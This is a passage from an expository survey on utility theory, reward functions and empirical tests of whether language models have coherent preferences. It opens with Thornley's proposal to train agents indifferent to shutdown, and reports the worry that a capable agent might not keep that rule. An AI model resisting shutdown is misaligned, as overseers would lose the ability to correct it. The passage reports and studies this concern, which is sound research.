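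The difficult part is training a capable agent to follow such a rule outside the situations it was trained on. Thornley recommends training on as wide a range of shutdown-related choices as possible, and agrees that the method would still rely on some generalization. He and his collaborators have begun with experiments in simple settings. These can show that a small agent can learn the rule, but not whether a much more capable one would keep following it. Wentworth and Lorell think a capable agent might not, because it could gain by filling in the gaps its designers left in its preferences.

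## From preferences over lotteries to reward functions

Designers often specify an AI agent's ends as numbers. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a *reward*. By trial and error, it learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of its rewards. Designers often discount later rewards, for instance by multiplying a reward's weight by 0.9 for each step of delay.

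The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this setup can capture any goal. His *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. The hypothesis assumes that an agent should weight possible results by their probabilities, which raises the question of whether the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem supports it.

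Whether rewards can express any goal depends on what counts as expressing one. If a goal is just a policy, rewards are always enough. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a designer can give a reward of +1 for every action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. Like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, this reward only describes behavior that someone has already worked out. It also treats all mistakes alike, which doesn't help an agent that can't learn the policy perfectly. A more demanding test is whether rewards can reproduce a person's whole ranking of possible results, including the bad ones.

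### A utility for whole histories

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the theorem to *histories*, which are finite sequences of observation-action pairs. A policy and an environment together assign a probability to every history of a given length, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over histories. If a person's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms, each history $h$ can be given a utility $u(h)$ such that she ranks the lotteries by expected utility.

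One can turn this utility into rewards without any further assumption. Let the reward for a step $t$ that follows history $h$ be the resulting change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. But calculating the latest reward may require a record of everything that came before. With ten possible observation-action pairs, there are $10^{1000}$ histories of a thousand steps, and the four axioms allow each to have a utility unrelated to the others. Most learning algorithms instead use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step.

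### The fifth axiom

To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery that begins with step $t$ and continues with lottery $A$. The axiom assigns each step a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 and requires, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$, that

$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \quad\text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}.$$

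Putting $t$ in front of two futures therefore multiplies the difference in their utilities by $\gamma(t)$. Suppose $\gamma(t) = 1$ and a fair coin decides which of two histories the agent gets. If one of the histories has to start with an extra step $t$, the agent must not care which one, even if she likes one history far more than the other and the extra step would delay it.

The proof is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. Taking $A$ to be a history $h$ and $B$ to be the empty history, the axiom and the expected-utility formula give

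$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Applying this equation repeatedly gives the utility of a history as a discounted sum of rewards, $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3) + \dots$. Conversely, any preferences that rank lotteries by the expected value of such a sum satisfy all five axioms.

Rewards have an arbitrary unit but, unlike von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, not an arbitrary zero point. Suppose a robot gets −1 for each step it takes to reach a door. A three-step route scores −3 and a five-step route scores −5. Adding 2 to every reward changes the scores to 3 and 5, so the robot now prefers the longer route. Adding a constant to the utility of every whole history would not have changed its preference.

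### Discounts that vary

Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary between steps, partly because of an argument in Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100.

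Suppose that staying on the high path forever is meant to be worth 50 more than staying on the middle one forever. Suppose also that jumping to the low path immediately is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, and that waiting one step before jumping lowers either value by 10. With a fixed discount $\gamma$, never jumping lowers the value by $10 + 10\gamma + 10\gamma^2 + \dots$, or $10/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, that is 100, so staying forever would have to be worth −30 on the high path and −20 on the middle one. Any other fixed discount also ranks staying on the high path below staying on the middle one, which contradicts the intended values.

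Giving each path its own discount solves the problem. Each step on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and each step on the middle path a reward of 0 and a discount of 7/8. Staying forever is then worth 50 on the high path and 0 on the middle one, and waiting one step before jumping is worth 60 and 70 respectively, as required.

Pitis derives such discounts from the usual axioms and three more about planning over time. He allows a discount above 1 on some steps, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. He also proves that for any fixed discount below 1, some reward function gives the best policy and its value correctly. But that reward function can rank the other policies wrongly, as it does here, and an agent that never finds the best policy may end up with a misranked one.

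Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach similar results from conditions on preference that are easier to interpret:

- *Memorylessness*: what has already happened never changes which of two futures is better. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything after it, and the multiplier may exceed 1.
- *Additivity*: replacing one past with another never changes a preference, even when the futures in question are only parts of larger lotteries. Every multiplier can then be 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards.
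- *Path-obliviousness*: only the starting and final states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics. The utility of a history is then the value of its final state minus the value of its starting state.

Bowling and colleagues prove that if the discount has no upper limit, their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. This result needs a small correction for a discount of 0, which makes everything after a step irrelevant, as when a game ends. All futures are then equally good, which the original form of memorylessness forbids. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, revise the condition to allow such endings.

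### The third parcel

A simple goal can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot should deliver up to two parcels, and any further delivery is worth nothing. The utilities of delivering zero, one, two and three parcels are 0, 1, 2 and 2. If every delivery looks the same to the robot, each one is the same step $d$, with the same reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$.

| Parcels that follow the first | Utility of those alone | Utility required with the first one added |
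|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The formula $r + \gamma u$ would have to turn 0, 1 and 2 into 1, 2 and 2, respectively. Turning 0 into 1 requires $r = 1$, and turning 1 into 2 then requires $\gamma = 1$, but these values turn 2 into 3. Changing the utilities while preserving their order doesn't help either. For two parcels to be better than one, $\gamma r$ must be positive, but for three to be exactly as good as two, $\gamma^2 r$ must be zero, which is impossible if $\gamma r$ is positive.

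Giving the robot a reward of 1 for every parcel could lead it to make a poor choice. Suppose it can either deliver two parcels for certain or take an even chance of delivering one or four. The robot takes the gamble because its expected reward is 2.5, even though the gamble's expected utility to the designer is only 1.5, compared with 2 for the safe option.

The designer can fix this by adding the number of parcels already delivered to the robot's observation. The first, second and third deliveries are then different steps, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and no discounting. The same method works for an example by David Abel and colleagues, in which an agent should take different actions in two states, but can take either action in either state. Once the observation includes the earlier action, a Markov reward can express this goal.

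If the observation included the entire history, a Markov reward could express any preferences that satisfy the four axioms. But the agent would never see the same observation twice, so it would have trouble learning from experience. Designers therefore need a short summary of the past that includes everything relevant to the goal. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that may depend on the full history, then uses the resulting representation as the basis for finding a smaller state.

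### Putting caution into the reward

A designer who dislikes risk can't expect the agent to share her caution, because the agent maximizes its average reward. Suppose a courier robot chooses between a job that pays \$36 for certain and one that pays \$100 or nothing with equal probability. If its reward is the number of dollars, it takes the gamble, which has an expected reward of 50. But if the designer's utility is the square root of the day's earnings, the sure job is worth 6 to her and the gamble only 5.

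She might try making the reward for each job the square root of what it pays. This gives the right choice for the first job of the day but not always for later ones. If the robot has already earned \$100, the sure job brings the day's utility to √136, or about 11.66. The gamble gives an even chance of √200 or √100, for an expected utility of about 12.07. She therefore wants the robot to gamble, but the job-by-job reward would still lead it to take the \$36. To match her preferences, the reward for each job must be the increase in the square root of the running total, and the robot's observation must include that total.

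This works because her caution comes entirely from the curvature of her utility for money. If she instead weighted probabilities with one of Buchak's risk functions, she could make the Allais choices. No reward function would reproduce those choices, even if the robot could observe the entire history.

### Objectives that no reward expresses

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain risk-averse, multi-objective and *modal* tasks. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that researchers should relax. Bowling and colleagues would reply that such objectives violate at least one of their axioms or assumptions. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a goal that violates the axioms can still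 be reasonable.

| Objective | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|
| A high average reward with a penalty for variance | Independence |
| A high average reward, with a limit on average damage | Independence and continuity |
| The lowest possible chance of catastrophe, then a high reward | Continuity |
| Several goals with no agreed way to trade them off | Completeness |

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the variance penalty with an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it first received gives a total of exactly 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the agent should choose the opposite, so it has to remember the first number.

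They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom, and adding the first number to the observation can address that. But penalizing variance also violates independence, as the example in the proof section showed, so a better observation can't make rewards reproduce the whole ranking. The agent will also abandon its plan if it evaluates the remaining choice afresh, because once it has received 1, choosing another 1 gives a certain total of 2, with no variance left to penalize. It therefore needs to be resolute, like McClennen's agent in the Allais tree. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) continues the work on risk by combining risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with more general kinds of discounting.

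Limits on averages produce a different kind of preference reversal. Suppose a robot should earn as much as possible while causing at most 0.1 breakages a day on average. Working slowly earns \$1 a day and breaks nothing, while working fast earns \$3 but causes 0.2 breakages, so working slowly is better. If each option is instead mixed with a 50% chance of doing nothing that day, the fast mixture averages 0.1 breakages, which is within the limit, and earns \$1.50 against \$0.50 for the slow one. The preference reverses, which violates independence.

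Continuity fails too. A half-and-half mixture of fast and slow work just meets the limit and earns \$2, so it is better than slow work. But replacing any part of it with fast work exceeds the limit and makes it worse than slow work. So no mixture of this half-and-half option with fast work is exactly as good as slow work. If fast and slow work are its only options, the robot does best by tossing a coin to choose between them, whereas an expected-utility maximizer never needs to randomize.

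Shakerinava and colleagues study agents that satisfy every axiom except continuity. They adapt Hausner's ranked lists of utilities to reinforcement learning, so that each step has a list of rewards instead of a single reward. In the simplest case, an axiom called *Safety First* makes any lottery with a chance of catastrophe worse than every safe lottery. A history then has two utilities. The first is 0 if the history is safe and −1 if it ends in catastrophe, so its expected value is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second is the discounted sum of rewards, but a catastrophe cancels all rewards earned before it. The agent uses the second only to break ties in the first.

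Such an agent never needs to randomize. If the discounts are below 1 and there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. By contrast, an optimal policy under a limit on averages may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that these properties don't require continuity.

They acknowledge that ranked objectives make sense only when the designer would never trade one for the other, and that a single reward may be enough in a known environment. For example, suppose a robot has finitely many policies, whose risks of catastrophe are either equal or at least one in a million apart, and whose expected rewards differ by at most 100. A penalty above 100 million for catastrophe then leads to the same choice of policy as ranking avoiding catastrophe above reward. In an unfamiliar environment, the designer may not know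 how large the penalty needs to be.

A designer with several goals may be unable to rank some results. Bowling and colleagues mention a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. If the designer has no view about how much delay a small energy saving is worth, her preferences are incomplete, and choosing a single reward would fix a tradeoff that she has left open.

No one alternative to Markov rewards is obviously better. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives according to the policy rankings each can express. Several of these methods can each express a task that the others can't. The most expressive methods can express every ranking that the simpler ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimize them efficiently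 in general.

### A bonus for keeping options open

Many current algorithms maximize expected reward plus a bonus for spreading choices over several actions, which helps the agent explore. In the standard version, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta q}$, where $q$ is the action's value and a larger $\beta$ makes the agent favor better actions more strongly. If $\beta = 1$ and two actions are each worth 1, the agent picks each with probability 1/2 and values the choice between them at $1 + \ln 2$, or about 1.69. Under the independence axiom, a coin toss between two things worth 1 must also be worth 1.

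Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, reconciles the bonus with expected utility by applying independence only to chance events in the environment. He uses other axioms for the agent's own choices. One requires the relative probability of two actions to depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. Another, which he calls a strong assumption, requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. These axioms and the condition that better options are never worse to have yield exactly the standard bonus. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose rather than having a result imposed.

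This interpretation is doubtful when the options are nearly identical. Pitis describes a language model with 11 equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase each other. The model chooses one of the paraphrases about 91 percent of the time. The ten paraphrases also add to the value of the choice under the same formula, although they all mean nearly the same thing. Pitis suggests grouping similar responses first, but the designer then has to decide which responses count as the same.

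## Do language models satisfy the axioms?

A *large language model*, such as GPT or Claude, has no list of utilities that anyone can look up, so researchers have to infer its preferences from its answers. They usually do this by *forced choice*, where they describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and tell the model to reply with one letter.

A model can answer the same prompt with different letters because it assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers therefore repeat each question and record how often the model chooses each outcome. They also swap the order of the outcomes, because some models tend to choose the same letter whichever outcome it labels.

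### Turning an axiom into a prompt

| Axiom | Test | Sign of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare two options in both orders, then improve one slightly and compare again | No settled choice before or after the improvement |
| Transitivity | Ask for all three choices among A, B and C | A over B, B over C and C over A |
| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, compare B with mixtures of A and C over a range of probabilities | B beats every mixture, or loses to every mixture |
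| Independence | Compare A with B, then mix each with C in the same proportion and compare again | The choice switches |

Forced choice is poorly suited to testing completeness, because a model with a preferential gap between two options still has to pick one. The test therefore needs the small improvement to one of the options. For transitivity, a model that chose at random between each pair of three options would produce cycles 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns of choice are cycles.

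The result of an independence test can depend on how the prompt describes the mixtures. It can present them in stages or as single lotteries with the probabilities multiplied out. Conlisk's human subjects made the Allais choices far less often when they saw the stages, so a model might pass one version of the test and fail the other.

Continuity is the hardest axiom to test. Suppose a model prefers a sure \$1 to every gamble between \$2 and death that it is offered, up to a 99.99 percent chance of the \$2. It may violate continuity, or it may start accepting the gamble at 99.9999999 percent. Testing higher probabilities would leave the same ambiguity. The economist Isaiah Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options. For example, an agent violates continuity if it ranks several utilities by priority and uses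 the lower ones only to break ties. But a single utility function can produce any finite set of that agent's choices if it gives the top-ranked utility enough weight.

The other three axioms are easier to refute, but passing a test covers only the options in it.

### Five hundred outcomes

Much of the recent debate is about an experiment that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked which outcome in each pair the model would prefer. Five models were proprietary (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2), and the rest were open models, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

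Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a selection of pairs and fitted a *random utility model* to the answers. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. If the draws for $x$ and $y$ have means $m_x$ and $m_y$ and variances $v_x$ and $v_y$, the language model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right).$$

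Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models than for smaller ones. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the rate of cycles among triples of outcomes fell below 1 percent in the largest, compared with 25 percent for a random chooser. Still, 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a 1 percent rate would mean about 200,000 cycles. Many triples are also easy, since almost any consistent chooser will rank a kayak above the asteroid. The rate could be much higher among outcomes that are close in value.

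Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. Decisiveness is a loose sign of it, because an agent can be indifferent between many outcomes and still have complete preferences.

To test expected utility, they added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome. They then compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models got larger, including for events whose probabilities the model had to supply. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election came close to an average over the possible candidates.

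This comparison requires more than the axioms do. In the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction, choices between lotteries set the utility scale, but here the scale comes from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. Suppose a model ranks lotteries exactly by expected utility, but the fitted numbers are the square roots of its von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. A fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities 1 and 0 would get a fitted number of about 0.71, while the fitted numbers of its prizes average 0.5. So a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model violates the axioms. A small gap is evidence that a model averages over outcomes, though Mazeika and colleagues didn't test independence directly by mixing a common third lottery into both options.

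They also looked for instrumental preferences, using 20 small scenarios in which one starting point leads to a good result more often than another. In larger models, the utilities of the starting points fitted better with the chances of reaching each result. The fit was much worse when they replaced the realistic chances with absurd ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. These models seem to rank means partly by their usual results.

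### When a model always answers A

GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between \$3,000 and a car, whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was \$10,000, and the car in both orders when it was \$1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o answers "A" to express indifference. On other close choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Averaging over the two orders counts such answers as an even split, and it improved the fitted utilities' predictions of held-out choices.

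GPT-4o could be indifferent between \$3,000 and the car, or it could have a preferential gap between them. The small-improvement test could distinguish these possibilities with an offer of \$3,100, but \$1,000 and \$10,000 are too far from \$3,000 to do so.

A model might also choose whichever option appears in a particular position, without comparing the options. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes this problem for Claude Opus, which split almost evenly on eight questions of taste, such as what to name a café. Without separate results for the two positions, one can't tell whether the model is indifferent or always picks the same position.

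Wording can also affect models' choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages and several phrasings of the question. But *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* reports that presenting 18 dilemmas to eight models in a second language changed choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average and flipped between two and six choices. These results are compatible because some close choices can flip even when the correlation is high.

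### Improving one of the options

If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should normally still prefer that outcome after it is improved. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, and human reviewers and GPT-5.5 checked them. The tested models then chose between each version and each of the same 30 alternatives 20 times. As an outcome improves, the share of times a model chooses it over any given alternative should never fall.

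On average over 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of these seven-step curves never fell. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time, but their choices between those versions and other outcomes didn't reliably follow the same order.

Several models took the test both with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

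| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Larger models didn't consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, both much smaller, scored about 60 percent without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average was 89 percent for outcomes about life and species and 39 percent for those about personal freedom.

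These percentages are not rates of intransitivity. A curve fails whether wins fall from 14 in 20 to 13 or from 20 to none, and even a model that fits the random utility formula perfectly can fail. Suppose an outcome has a mean utility of 1, its improved version 1.2, and the alternative 0, with variances of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 respectively. The improved version has a higher mean utility than the original but beats the alternative only 80 percent of the time, while the original beats it 84 percent of the time.

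The test can also be too easy, because a flat curve passes even if the improvements have no effect on the model. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its curves were notably flat and it had written the ladders. The comparison of sizes within the GPT-5.4 family is therefore more informative than the overall average, and it counts against the idea that larger models are always more coherent.

### Choices with stated risks

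Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on each of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and scored them by the share of their decisions that complied. Across several model families, compliance was higher with reasoning on. The researchers considered models without reasoning too inconsistent for utility estimates to mean much, so they studied risk in more detail using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reasoning on.

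Some of the axiom tests gave the model a clear goal, while others left more to its judgment. A model told to earn as much money as possible can satisfy independence by calculating expected values correctly. This shows that it can carry out a goal it was given, but not what it would prefer without one.

When Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one, its preference switched sharply at the point where the expected values were equal. Tak and colleagues fitted Prelec's probability weighting function to its choices and found that both the weighting function and the model's utility for money were close to linear. The model therefore behaved almost as if it maximized expected dollars. The axioms don't require this, because they also allow a curved utility for money.

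Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a known 50 percent chance of winning to a bet on an unknown mix. That preference alone is consistent with expected utility, because the model might assign the unknown mix a less than 50 percent chance of winning. The model violates Savage's axioms only if it also prefers the known chance when the winning and losing results are swapped.

A prompt could easily change these attitudes to risk. When Tak and colleagues prompted the model to simulate fear, it refused nearly every gamble, however favorable. Adding a signal for fear directly to the model's internal activations had a milder effect. Compliance with the axioms fell only modestly in both cases. It is therefore unclear whether such tests measure the model's preferences or those of the character a prompt tells it to play.

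*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, July 2026) reports a different result on risk. Twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, chose between investments described by their average return and standard deviation. The models had to reply with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. The difference from Qwen3-4B could come from the lack of reasoning or from the investment setting, where caution is common advice.

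Their method uses the scores, called *logits*, from which a model calculates the probability of each token. If options A and B have scores $u_A$ and $u_B$, then

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}\right),$$

where the *temperature* $\tau$ is a setting that controls how random the choice is. With a gap of 1 in favor of A, the model chooses A about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5, when A and B are the only possible replies. The ranking stays the same. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly from the open models and estimated them from repeated choices for the proprietary ones.

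The models' rankings of investments were almost perfectly transitive, but the models did worse on two other tests. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change the odds between the first two. The second result violates what economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This property is different from the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. A model that ranked investments by mean minus variance could satisfy all the properties that Buchanan and Foster tested and still violate that axiom. Their completeness test measures the probability that the reply is one of the offered labels, so it shows whether the model follows the format rather than whether it can compare the options.

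Helzner measures how strongly expected utility influences a model's choices, rather than giving the model a pass or fail. In his formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\alpha \cdot EU}$, where $EU$ is the option's expected utility. At $\alpha = 0$ the model is equally likely to choose any option, and as $\alpha$ grows it chooses the best one more reliably. With $\alpha = 10$, it chooses an option worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 about 73 percent of the time.

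Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using decisions about insurance claims and bets on Ellsberg-style urns. He varied the temperature and detected a structured effect on $\alpha$ in two of the four combinations of model and task. He could infer little from the choices about the models' beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. The formula also assumes that an option's value to the model is its subjective expected utility, so the method can't detect ambiguity aversion.

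### Probabilities that models supply

Tests that state the odds leave out much of what an agent has to do, such as estimating the odds itself. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, in a separate prompt, for the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100 percent. Over 60 scenarios, the average total was about 117 for GLM-4.7-flash, 110 for GPT-5.4, 104 for Gemini Pro 3.1, 95 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other eleven models, including Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large and Qwen3-235B, all averaged more than 100.

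Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100 optimism, but overestimating the chance of failure raises the total just as much. In either case, the answers break the laws of probability. But when a scenario stated the relevant rate, the models reported it and the totals were correct. A model could therefore handle every lottery correctly and still lack coherent probabilities for a decision about an unfamiliar project.

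A model that trades on incoherent answers can also lose money. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed how to exploit language models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their intransitive preferences with money pumps. They also proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards to remove the weakness. But Andrews also cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that the probabilities models report don't fully explain their choices. Correcting the reported probabilities might therefore leave the choices unchanged.

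### A penalty for incoherence

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train models. A developer can generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers, and calculate how far they are from meeting a theorem's conditions. Andrews calls the method label-free because it requires no human ratings or record of what happened. Training could then include a penalty that is zero when the answers are coherent.

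His penalty for probabilities is the largest sure profit a bookmaker could make per dollar staked. Suppose a model gives a new company a 65 percent chance of success and a 45 percent chance of failure. The bookmaker stakes 50 cents on each side by selling the model half of a \$1 ticket on success and half of one on failure, at the model's own prices.

| | Company succeeds | Company fails |
|---|---|---|
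| Bookmaker receives for the two half-tickets | \$0.55 | \$0.55 |
| Bookmaker pays out | \$0.50 | \$0.50 |
| Profit | \$0.05 | \$0.05 |

No other way of dividing the dollar guarantees more, so the penalty is 0.05. In general, the penalty for two such estimates is half the distance between their sum and 1. Lowering either estimate by one percentage point reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training can use the penalty to improve the answers. With more events, a computer finds the best Dutch book by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a sum under constraints.

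A second penalty applies to inconsistent spending. Suppose a model has \$10. When apples cost \$1 and pears \$2, it buys two apples and four pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for \$8, so no utility function that favors having more fruit fits both purchases. The penalty is 0.2 because treating each budget as a fifth smaller is just enough to remove the conflict. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found almost no inconsistency of this kind in GPT-3.5, whose average efficiency was above 0.997 out of 1. But their problems had only two goods, which left few opportunities for inconsistent choices.

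Andrews's third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. The model divides a budget among securities that each pay out in one state of the world, and the penalty is zero only if a single probability function and a single risk-averse utility function fit all the model's purchases. He found no earlier study that applied this kind of test to language models.

There is some evidence that training can change what these tests measure. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to adopt several preset attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched those attitudes. Andrews cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent.

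He also warns that "coherence is not enough." The model could remove the first penalty by giving the company a 99 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of failure, even if most such companies fail. Its preferences could also be coherent but bad. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and a model could apply that exchange rate with perfect consistency.

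The choice of axioms matters for the same reason. A penalty for violating the axioms of subjective expected utility would train a model out of ambiguity aversion, which may be reasonable caution when nobody knows the odds. Andrews suggests weaker conditions for designers who want to allow it. Penalties that push a model toward complete preferences could also remove the preference gaps that Thornley wants to use to make agents indifferent to when they are shut down.

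### From answers to behavior

A model that picks outcome A in a questionnaire may do nothing to bring A about. Mazeika and colleagues went a step beyond forced choice by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Their answers were therefore somewhat consistent across the two question formats, but the open questions did not test whether the models would act to bring about the outcomes they named.

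In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved in different groups. Fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices, so the earlier finding that models' stated preferences are orderly also applied to these models.

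They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the model's work won. That outcome was near the top of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Three other models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promise.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the text written with it |
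|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The result of the appeal to effort rules out the two simplest explanations: that the models were already writing as well as they could, or that the judges couldn't see the difference.

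An expected-utility maximizer might still ignore the promise if it thought no sponsor existed, because better work would then have almost no chance of bringing about the outcome. The models did poorer work for harmful causes, which suggests that they didn't simply disregard the sponsor, but training to avoid helping with harmful projects could explain that result without any calculation of consequences. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give a model good evidence that its work affects the outcome, and then vary how much difference the work makes.
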